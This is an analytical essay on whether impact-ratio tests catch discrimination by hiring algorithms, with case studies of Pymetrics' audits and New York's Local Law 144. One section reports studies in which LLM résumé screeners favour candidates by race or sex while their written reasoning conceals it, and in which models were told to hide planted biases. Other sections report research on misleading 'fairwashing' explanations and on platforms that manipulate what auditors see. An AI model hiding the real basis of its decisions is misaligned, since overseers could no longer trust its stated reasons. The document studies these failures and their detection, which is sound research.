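A smaller sample helps her only against tests of statistical significance. If she tests the model on 25 people from each group, a significance test at the 5% level will miss a gap as large as 50% versus 31% about seven times in ten.

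The choice of pool matters most when nobody has applied. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a tool that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Suppose it recommends seven men and three women. If the pool is everyone on the platform, 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.43. If the pool is only the 210 men and 90 women who already work in the industry, the ratio is 1.00. The developer chooses the pool, and either choice is defensible.

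A developer acting in good faith can still build a model that falls short of 0.80, because the developer has to guess who will apply. A model that reaches 0.80 with applicants in New York may fail to reach it with applicants in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Raghavan and Kim add that there may be no useful model that reaches it in both places. A regulator can't easily solve the problem by keeping one test set for all models, because a model that scores video interviews needs videos and a model that scores a questionnaire needs answers to that questionnaire.

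As a remedy, Raghavan and Kim want developers to use data from before a model is deployed to report how accurate it is overall, how accurate it is within each group, and whether people with the same score perform equally well regardless of group. Before deployment, the developer has records of how past employees performed, but once the model is choosing applicants, nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have done.

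These checks would expose the lottery in the two-group example. The 400 people selected from group B average about 0.27 standard deviations above the cutoff if the employer fills the gap by lottery, compared with 0.47 if it fills the gap by score. As long as scores predict performance, the difference would show up in the employees' work. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later claims, since immunity would give it a reason to manipulate the audit.

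### Choosing the lucky model

Another problem arises when a developer tries many models and reports the one that looks fairest. If she compares enough of them, she will eventually find one with a small disparity on her test data, but the disparity may be larger on other data. Black, Gillis and Hall's *D-Hacking*, a conference paper from June 2024, compares this to "p-hacking" in social science, where a researcher who runs enough analyses will eventually find a statistically significant result by luck.

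They trained four common types of model on about 2,750 Boston mortgage applications, using software designed to shrink the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times. Each type of model was right between 92% and 94% of the time on average, so there was little reason to choose between them on accuracy. The gaps, in percentage points, were as follows.

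| Model type | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the split that most flattered logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was the worst of the four by a factor of about two, but it looked like the best on one of the ten splits. A developer who used only that split would choose logistic regression in good faith, and one who wanted to keep it could report only that split.

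The same experiment on a German credit dataset is weaker evidence than the mortgage result, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Logistic regression again had the largest average gap and again looked best on one split, with a gap of 0.8 points. But the dataset has only 1,000 people and each test used 200 of them, so chance alone moves the gap by six or seven points. The average gaps for the four model types ranged only from 8.1 to 9.2 points, so having the largest one means very little.

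Black and colleagues measured the difference between selection rates rather than their ratio, but a ratio can be abused in the same way. Suppose a model's long-run ratio is 0.75 and the developer tests it on 1,000 people from each group. The model has about an 11% chance of scoring 0.80 or better. If the developer can repeat the test on ten fresh samples, the model has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once.

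Averaging over many splits would deal with this kind of luck, but not with a change in the population. Black and colleagues also trained models on data from one place and tested them on data from another. When they moved from the county that contains Boston to a more rural area nearby, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6. When they moved income-prediction models from California to Tennessee, the gap for the support vector machine rose from 3.3 points, the smallest of the four, to 11.5, and logistic regression then had the smallest gap. The gap grew for every type of model in both moves.

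They argue that because courts make plaintiffs show that a disparity is not a fluke, a firm that claims its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard. They want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document all the analyses they run. That seems right for the mortgage example, where a reader who saw all ten splits could not have been misled. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) also warns that a reduction in disparity on the training data may not carry over to new people.

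### Groups inside groups

A developer can also satisfy the ratio for every group she checks and fail badly for a combination of them. Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in a 2018 paper, which Black and colleagues summarize. Imagine four subgroups of equal size:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| White applicants | 60% | 20% | 40% |
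| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 by race and 1.00 by sex, but Black men are selected at a third the rate of Black women, and white women at a third the rate of white men. If the developer had enforced the ratio for race and sex separately, her instructions would have allowed this result.

She could enforce it for every combination, and Kearns and colleagues wrote software that aims to do so. Black and colleagues tried it on the German credit data with five random splits. Logistic regression had the smallest gap between men and women on the first split, at under one point, but the largest gap on average, at 9.9 points. The method addresses subgroups but does not stop a developer from choosing a split that happens to show a small gap.

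Checking more subgroups also leaves fewer people in each. If four subgroups had 100 people each and the same true selection rate of 50%, the lowest measured rate would still fall below four-fifths of the highest about 40% of the time. An auditor who applied the rule to every combination would therefore raise many false alarms, but applying it only to race and to sex would miss the disparity in the table above.

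### Explanations that mislead auditors

If the ratio misses so much, an alternative is to ask a firm why its model made its decisions. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest firm could give a misleading answer. They trained one model on 1994 census data to predict which Americans earned more than $50,000, and another to predict which offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years. The rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between the sexes in the income model and by 17 points between racial groups in the reoffending model. The researchers then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated each model's decisions but appeared fairer, so that a firm could present the rules as an explanation of its model.

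For the income model, the researchers found a list of rules that agreed with 91% of the decisions and had a gap of only 6 points. For the reoffending model, the best list agreed with 75% and had a gap of 8 points. An auditing tool that ranks inputs by how much they matter put sex second for the income model and last for the list of rules explaining it. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had turned down, the researchers also found a list that agreed with the decision about her and showed no gap among people similar to her.

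A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), reported that a misleading explanation built for one set of complainants could also justify later decisions about other people and could carry over to other models.

The agreement of 75% is low enough that an auditor who could try the real model on a few dozen cases would soon find contradictions. A woman who sees only the explanation of her own rejection cannot test the model this way. But a false explanation does not change any decisions, so anyone who counted the income model's actual decisions would still find a gap of 13 points.

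Counting decisions also has a weakness when the firm controls which decisions the auditor sees. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies platforms that manipulate their answers to an auditor, who checks them against prior knowledge of the task. The audits used between 100 and 5,000 samples. In one test, of smile recognition in celebrity photographs, the unfairness a platform could hide shrank to zero as the number of samples grew. In many other tests, a platform could still hide some unfairness at the largest sample size.

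*Fairness Auditing* (2026) looks at a company that alters some of its decisions and an auditor who can check only a limited number of them. The auditor's best strategy is to check the smaller group first, because each altered decision there changes that group's selection rate more. An outcome test is therefore safe from false explanations only if the auditor counts the decisions that real people received.

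### Counting outcomes when the stated reasons are silent

The best argument for outcome tests is that they don't require an honest explanation or an accurate record of who deserved to be selected. Raghavan and Kim also call such tests "aspirational", because they do not take existing inequalities as given and they prompt people to ask why the groups differ.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a good test of this argument. Many can write out their reasoning before they answer, so an employer that uses one to screen résumés can get a reason for every decision. If those reasons were reliable, the employer could read them to look for discrimination.

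Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models pairs of résumés that were identical except for signs of the candidate's race or sex, such as the name, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple test, interview rates were nearly equal across groups. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. One model's gap grew from 2 points to 11.

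The researchers searched the written reasoning by keyword and had another language model read it. Neither method found any mention of race or sex as a factor. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing only the candidate's race or sex reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model did not acknowledge this in its reasoning for any of them.

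Removing names does not fully solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous résumés that listed membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The college was probably a proxy for race. It could also have signalled prestige or region, but the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

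They did this by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguished, say, Black from white candidates in a separate set of made-up cases, and shifting it to a neutral midpoint while the model read a résumé. The method brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Unlike training to a ratio, it acts on the model's use of race or sex and does not aim for particular selection rates. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial model does not normally have.

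Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. One language model proposed features that might sway a decision and wrote pairs of applications that differed only in one of them. The researchers then checked whether the model under test decided the pairs differently and whether its reasoning cited the feature. On 1,336 hiring cases, five of the seven models tested favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, usually without citing gender or race in their reasoning. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points. One model also preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for Spanish.

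Arcuschin and colleagues counted a feature as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that the feature had reversed. They tested their method by planting biases in a model and instructing it not to reveal half of them. The method detected 85% of these hidden biases. Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception on one race-related feature, mentioning race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok also had some racial preferences in hiring that its reasoning mostly left out.

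These experiments strongly support comparing outcomes rather than reading explanations. They give less support to the four-fifths rule, because a gap in percentage points breaks the rule only if it is more than a fifth of the higher selection rate. A gap of 12 points breaks it if the favoured group's rate is below 60%, but a gap of 5 points does so only below 25%, and a gap of 3 points only below 15%. An employer that interviewed half of its applicants would pass with most of the gaps that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

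One experiment, *AgentFairBench* (2026), did report impact ratios. It tested language models that act as agents, and the ratio fell below 0.80 in one of 34 comparisons. A version of Claude Sonnet selected 64.6% of candidates with names typical of Black women and 50% of those with names typical of white men, a ratio of 0.774. This comparison used only 24 invented profiles, so it is weak evidence about any system in use. It compared combinations of race and sex, and calculating separate ratios for race and for sex could have averaged the gap away.

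The researchers in all these experiments used matched pairs of candidates, so any difference in outcome had to come from the feature they had changed. Employers lack this advantage because real applicants differ in many ways at once. A comparison of their selection rates mixes the model's treatment of a name with the effects of everything else on the résumé. It also requires far more people. To detect a 3-point gap at a selection rate near 50%, an employer would need over 2,000 unmatched applicants in each group.

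Another difficulty is that the gaps do not always favour the same group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to models current in mid-2026, on 24,024 pairs of applications each, and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between generations. The only model that favoured names typical of white people also favoured men, while models that favoured names typical of Black people tended to favour women. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found less bias by race and sex in recent models but a persistent bias by educational background, which a ratio for race or sex would reflect only if education correlated with either.

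Suppose a model selects 40% of white applicants and 31% of Black applicants based on the contents of their résumés, partly because it weighs a factor irrelevant to the job. Its ratio is 0.78, so it fails. If the model also adds three points for names typical of Black people, the rates become 40% and 34%, and it passes at 0.85. The irrelevant factor still excludes the Black applicants it excluded before, except those for whom the extra points offset it. White applicants with the same résumés now have a claim of disparate treatment. A developer who tests only the ratio would record the change as an improvement.

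## Pymetrics: hiring models built to pass the ratio

Pymetrics, a hiring-software company founded in 2013, built the four-fifths rule into how it made its models. In a white paper for employers, Pymetrics (2023) wrote that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms" to comply with the EEOC's rules. It has let outsiders see more of its work than most vendors have. In 2020 a team of computer scientists read its code and confirmed that it enforced the rule. A second team later obtained the results of 4.2 million real applications and found many positions where the ratio was below 0.80.

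### The games and the model

Applicants to Pymetrics' clients played 12 or 16 short online games adapted from psychology experiments. The software recorded their play to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and altruism. A model built for each job turned this record into a score between 0 and 1 and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers probably never looked at applications from those who scored lower, because the average position attracted about 2,400 applications. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report that the models recommended 58% of applicants on average.

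To build a model, Pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the same job play the games. The employer rated these people as high performers, according to Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The training software then looked for what distinguished them from a sample of other players in Pymetrics' database.

The employer wants someone who will do the job well, but the model predicts who plays the games like current staff, which is a proxy. The comparison group was other players rather than employees who had done the job badly, so a model could learn traits that had helped staff get hired but had nothing to do with how well they worked. In the case that the auditors studied most closely, the model classified 72% of players correctly. That measures how well it recognised the employer's staff, and nobody outside the company has checked how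 well such scores predict job performance.

The traits recorded by the games could also act as proxies for race and sex, which were not inputs. In the auditors' data, 30% to 47% of the traits differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test. Between racial groups, 18% to 33% of the comparisons showed significant differences.

### The search for a model that passed

Pymetrics tested its models on a separate set of players, which it called the bias group. It typically contained more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with each demographic group equally represented. The software tried many combinations of traits and looked for one that predicted well with little disparity. The finished model had to reach a ratio of 0.80 by race and by sex at two cutoffs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. If no model passed, Pymetrics asked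 the employer to reconsider which staff to use as examples, and if that didn't help, it released no model.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes the company's manual as calling bias testing "a threshold measurement", meaning that a model either passed or failed. When two models predicted equally well, the data scientist was supposed to choose the less biased one, so the ratio still had some influence among models that passed. But a slightly more accurate model with a ratio of 0.81 would be chosen over a slightly less accurate one at 0.95, which is why a model optimized under such a rule tends to end up near 0.80.

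Pymetrics also had a legal reason to stop there. A company can justify choosing a less accurate model to meet the regulators' four-fifths rule. But Wilson and colleagues warn that giving up accuracy to meet a standard regulators haven't set, such as equal treatment of Black women as a separate group, could create grounds for a legal dispute.

### The 2020 audit

Pymetrics paid for the first outside check under a $104,465 contract with Northeastern University, where Christo Wilson is a professor. It paid in three instalments, all before the auditors delivered their findings. Wilson discloses that he also agreed not to work for the company's competitors (Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*). Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors made it public, but it could not block the results. Four Pymetrics employees co-authored the 2021 conference paper about the audit, but the auditors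 wrote the final report on their own.

The auditors read the code behind seven finished models, five of which Pymetrics had picked at random from its previous six months of work. Only one model came with its training and test data, so the auditors concentrated on that one.

They found that the code calculated the ratio correctly for both sexes and five racial groups and did not use race or sex as an input. They then tried to get a biased model past the tests by doctoring the employee data, for example by overloading it with white men. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model or produced one that passed. They also checked how the software filled gaps in the records, because Black players had more missing values. Other ways of filling the gaps made no real difference, and the model passed at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile.

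The software did not prevent a data scientist from releasing an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and on a second data scientist who reviewed the first one's work. The auditors considered this reasonable protection against carelessness and sabotage.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics had passed and that its process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of that rule or to test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job.

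Two other gaps in the audit mattered more. The auditors could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job, and they did not examine the company's yearly retests of its models on real applicants. Pymetrics said it replaced any model that failed a retest, and the auditors cited this as a reason to worry less about the bias group. The audit therefore showed that the company tested its models properly on its own test data, but not whether the retests caught problems that the test data missed.

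Brookings, a research institute in Washington, later reviewed the early audits of hiring algorithms and argued that auditing alone will not produce accountability. HR Brew (2022) found that three vendors used the word "audit" for very different exercises. Pymetrics had asked computer scientists to test its engineering, HireVue had hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and Humanly had its chatbot's vocabulary checked.

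The payment is a smaller problem than the audit's scope, since the auditors published the contract and disclosed what they had left out. But an employer choosing a product is more likely to remember that it passed than what the audit omitted. Sarah Bana, who worked on the later study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected Pymetrics to be an example of best practice because its published audits showed no measurable bias.

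### 4.2 million applications, position by position

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave it no veto over their findings. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers first combined all the applications, as the company had done in its own published analysis. They then tested positions separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

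| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions combined | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
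| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the row above | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group passes comfortably in the pooled figures. In the separate tests, a position counted as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Running hundreds of significance tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

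The corrected count is better for judging the vendor as a whole. But a lawsuit over one job tests only the results for that job, and the researchers note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. By either count, Black applicants faced adverse impact at far more positions than white applicants did.

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact on them, and 30.7% of all Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Fewer than a quarter of the 82 positions accounted for about 80% of the affected applications. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that the models would have made 11,513 more recommendations if they had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the best-off group at each position. The estimated shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320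 recommendations across 47 positions. It was larger because more Asian people applied, submitting 115,317 applications to those positions.

On the whole, the ratios at these 82 positions were well below the threshold. Dividing the shortfall by the applications gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points between Black applicants' recommendation rate and the best-off group's, with large positions given the most weight. Even if the models had recommended everyone in the best-off group, the overall ratio would have been only 0.71. If they had recommended 65% of that group, it would have been 0.56.

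The results by sex were much better: 17 positions, or 1.8%, had adverse impact on women, and one had adverse impact on men. Combinations of race and sex, which the auditors had agreed to leave out, looked worse than race alone. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and about 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men.

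### How pooling hides a failure

Suppose a vendor has two clients, a warehouse and a bank. The warehouse's model recommends 70% of every group. The bank's model recommends 40% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |
| Bank | 200 of 500 (40%) | 72 of 300 (24%) |
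| Combined | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 562 of 1,000 (56%) |

In the combined figures, Black applicants do slightly better than white applicants, but only because more of them applied to the warehouse, whose model recommends most applicants. The better combined result doesn't help the Black applicants whom the bank's model rejected, just as the promotion of other Black employees did not help Winnie Teal.

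Pooling can also hide opposite disparities. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet shows equal rates overall. If one group applies mainly to selective jobs, pooling can also produce a gap even when both groups have equal rates within every position.

In the Pymetrics data, the average ratio for Black applicants falls from 0.90 to 0.84 when applicants are compared within each position. Grouping positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, 15 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants before correction, but the occupation as a whole had a ratio of 0.81, above the 0.80 threshold. Only architecture and engineering fell below the threshold as a group, for both Black and Asian applicants.

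The 1978 guidelines apply the ratio job by job, and the researchers call the pooled analysis improper, or at least incomplete. Pymetrics' own manual also called for a separate test of every combination of position and location, but the figures the company published were pooled. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), which Pymetrics commissioned to comply with New York's audit law, covers applications from 2022, the last year of the researchers' data. It gives ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, marks the result "PASS", and leaves out 200,486 people whose race and sex were unknown.

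A practical argument for pooling is that many positions have too few applicants to test. Bommasani and colleagues could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. A pooled figure might reveal a fault that all of a vendor's models share, but it cannot establish that any particular model passes.

### How a model could pass the test and fail in use

A model with a ratio of exactly 0.80 in testing will often fall a little below that with real applicants, but this doesn't explain an average gap as large as the one at the 82 positions. A bias group of 10,000 people divided equally among five racial groups has 2,000 in each. If two of those groups had true selection rates of 50% and 40%, the measured ratio would usually be between 0.75 and 0.86. Choosing the model with the highest measured ratio from many candidates would add some error, but probably not enough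 for a model with a true ratio of 0.56 to pass.

A more likely explanation is that the applicants differed from the people in the bias group. Pymetrics drew the bias group from past applicants to other employers and matched it to a job by language, by whether people played on a phone or a computer, and occasionally by region. Suppose a model rewards quick reactions, and Black and white players in the bias group are equally quick. If a warehouse's white applicants are mostly students and its Black applicants are mostly in mid-career, the model will recommend more of the white applicants, and no one could have predicted this from the original test.

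Some of the models may also never have had to pass the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics customized its process for some clients, and according to Wilson and colleagues this could include changing which groups it tested or replacing the rule with another standard. The rule also does not apply outside the United States, where many of the employers were. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how Pymetrics developed each model, so they could not tell which of these explanations applied.

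The yearly retests should have caught many of the failures, because the large positions that drew most of the affected applications had more than enough Black applicants to reveal a 29-point gap. The retests may have caught some, but a yearly check can come after most of the applicants for a job already have their scores. Pymetrics has not published the results for each position. Harver, which bought the company in 2022, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment (*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, 2026).

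### Rejection by every employer

Applicants could also fail at several companies for the same reason. Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who applied to a second employer was usually judged on the same results. At least 42 models served more than one employer. Anyone who applied within that period to two employers that shared a model received the same score from both.

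Few people in the data did that, but different models also tended to reject the same people. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% got none, or about 21 people. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four positions, and one in 6,000 from all ten. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's rejection rate, and still found significantly more people rejected from every position than independent decisions would produce.

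They then had Pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 people. Everyone passed at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually faced. Under that limit, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

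It is less clear how much of this is due to the shared vendor. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies. Total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies' decisions were independent. But Kline and colleagues had made the résumés about equally appealing, so the employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate employers might all reject the same person because each judged her correctly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection.

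The impact ratio cannot detect this harm. If every employer's model rejected the same people, 42% of each racial group, the ratio would be 1.00 at every employer, and those people would never get past the first screen. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, said that when one vendor dominates, its "quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector".

### What the ratio missed and what it found

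If Pymetrics' developers stopped as soon as a model passed, the ratios might bunch just above 0.80, but the published results do not show whether they do. Bommasani and colleagues plot the ratios in an appendix by sex and by combinations of race and sex, but not by race alone, and do not report a test for bunching. The average ratios for Black women, Black men and Asian women are all between 0.80 and 0.81, but an average near 0.80 could come from ratios spread widely on both sides of it. Ratios from the bias group would be better evidence than ratios from real applicants, whose differences would blur any bunching.

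Missing data also limit the study. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because some employers did not let Pymetrics ask. The researchers expect that they therefore undercounted the positions with adverse impact, and they are probably right. The gaps could be larger or smaller among people who did not answer. Only 16% of applicants are known to live in the United States, and more than half have no recorded country, so American law would not cover many of the positions that failed its test.

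Adverse impact does not by itself make an employer liable. The researchers could not measure whether the scores predicted job performance, or whether Pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost. They also did not know whom the employers eventually hired, and had no comparable data on human screening. The nearest figure is from Kline and colleagues, who found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. That experiment used matched résumés, so its 7% and the 10.6% at Pymetrics measure different things.

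Pymetrics searched for models that passed the ratio, discarded those that did not, and paid outsiders to confirm that the process worked. A quarter of Black applicants' applications still went to positions with adverse impact on them. This is a serious failure of the safeguard, but the constraint may still have reduced adverse impact. Nobody has published results for the models Pymetrics would have built without it, and those might have been worse. The researchers did not find adverse impact on Black applicants, after correction, at nearly 90% of the positions tested, although some of those positions had too few applicants to reveal a moderate gap.

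The same evidence also supports outcome tests, because the researchers found the failure by using the four-fifths ratio. They needed only each applicant's race, position and result. The ratio worked much better as a check on real applicants' results than as a target on a test set the developer had assembled.

Pymetrics has since reported better pooled figures. Its *Understanding Your Assessment* summarizes a July 2025 audit of applications from 2024. Black applicants had the highest recommendation rate of the main racial groups, at 59.0%, and Asian applicants had a ratio of 0.914. The company told employers that these results "indicate that our assessments are fair". These figures again combine all the positions, so they don't show whether Pymetrics fixed the ones that failed.

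## New York City's law requiring published impact ratios

Pymetrics commissioned its audit of 2022 applications to comply with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The law requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate the software's impact ratios every year, and to post a summary on their websites. It sets no minimum ratio, so New York is a test of what disclosure does without one. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software, although applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law.

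### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening them for jobs or promotions in the city. It can cover résumé-screening software that picks people for interview, even if a manager makes the final choice. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023 after two delays.

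The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed the law's reach. The law now covers software only if the employer considers nothing but its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same model and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its decisions. Software is also exempt if a person set its inputs and weights by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

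An auditor must calculate impact ratios for men and women, for the racial and ethnic categories in federal employment reports, and for every combination of sex and race or ethnicity, which the 1978 guidelines don't require. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it, including which characteristics the software will assess. The notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

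The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, about a fifth of what Boston paid to settle with four people over its hair test. The true maximum could be higher, because the law does not specify whether the fine applies per system, per job posting or per applicant.

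### Why the median is the wrong place to look

For software that selects people, the city uses the familiar ratio of selection rates. Much hiring software only produces a score, so the city defined a second ratio. The auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it (the "scoring rate"), and divides by the highest group's share:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{P(\text{score} > \text{median} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{score} > \text{median} \mid \text{highest-scoring group})}.$$

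This in effect assumes that every employer passes half of its applicants, but an employer with 1,000 applicants and 20 interview slots cares about the top 2%. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued that neither this measure nor the city's earlier proposal to compare average scores can reliably detect bias, because groups' scores can differ elsewhere in the range. They worked at Holistic AI, which sells these audits and would have to use the measure they criticized.

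Two invented cases show how much the median can leave out. In both, groups A and B are the same size and have normally distributed scores. In the first, B's average is 0.28 standard deviations below A's. In the second, the averages are equal, but B's scores are a fifth less spread out.

| | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the score that 10% of A reaches |
|---|---|---|
| B's average slightly lower | 0.80 | 0.59 |
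| Same average, B less spread out | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The first employer could publish a ratio of 0.80 while interviewing members of B at 59% of A's rate. The second could publish a ratio of 1.00 while interviewing members of B at slightly less than 59% of A's rate. By contrast, an employer that rejects only the lowest scorers will usually have a better ratio than the one it publishes. The auditor can avoid both errors by calculating the ratio at the cutoff the employer uses, but the rule doesn't require this.

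### Whose applicants count

An audit must normally use results from real applicants, which is better than using volunteers, as Pymetrics did in its bias group. However, the applicants can come from many employers, and an employer may rely on the combined figures if it contributed its own data or has never used the software before. The rule sets no minimum contribution and does not require separate results for each job. The city's worked example combines several employers, which is how Pymetrics' failures were hidden. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between combined and position-level ratios.

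If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Only 16% of the reports used test data, but some of it was useless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another's test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Random scores will give every large group a ratio near 1.00, regardless of how the software scores real applicants.

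An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but a minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 2% of 168 is about three people. Two groups of four people are therefore included, and one of them ties for the highest scoring rate, at three out of four. Asian women, at three out of 12, get a ratio of 0.33. With groups this small, a perfectly fair tool would almost always produce some ratio below 0.80. Yet a vendor with a million applicants could leave out the ratio for a group of 19,000, which is large enough to measure precisely.

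The auditor still has to publish an excluded group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues examined, auditors left out 20% of the ratios under this exclusion, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### Who published

Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

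The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones hiding a bad result, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who carried out audits or did related work. Auditors often struggled to get data from vendors, which have no duties under the law. Some auditors inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this, and one client with no data on sex had assumed that half were men and half were women. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar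 results".

Nine of the 17 described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address because their clients cared about it. The city had left the threshold out of its law, but employers still treated 0.80 as a pass mark because publishing a lower ratio could help a plaintiff or draw a federal agency's attention.

The city did little to make employers publish impact ratios. According to Wright and colleagues, it relied on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her wouldn't know to complain. When Gerchick and colleagues published their paper in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action.

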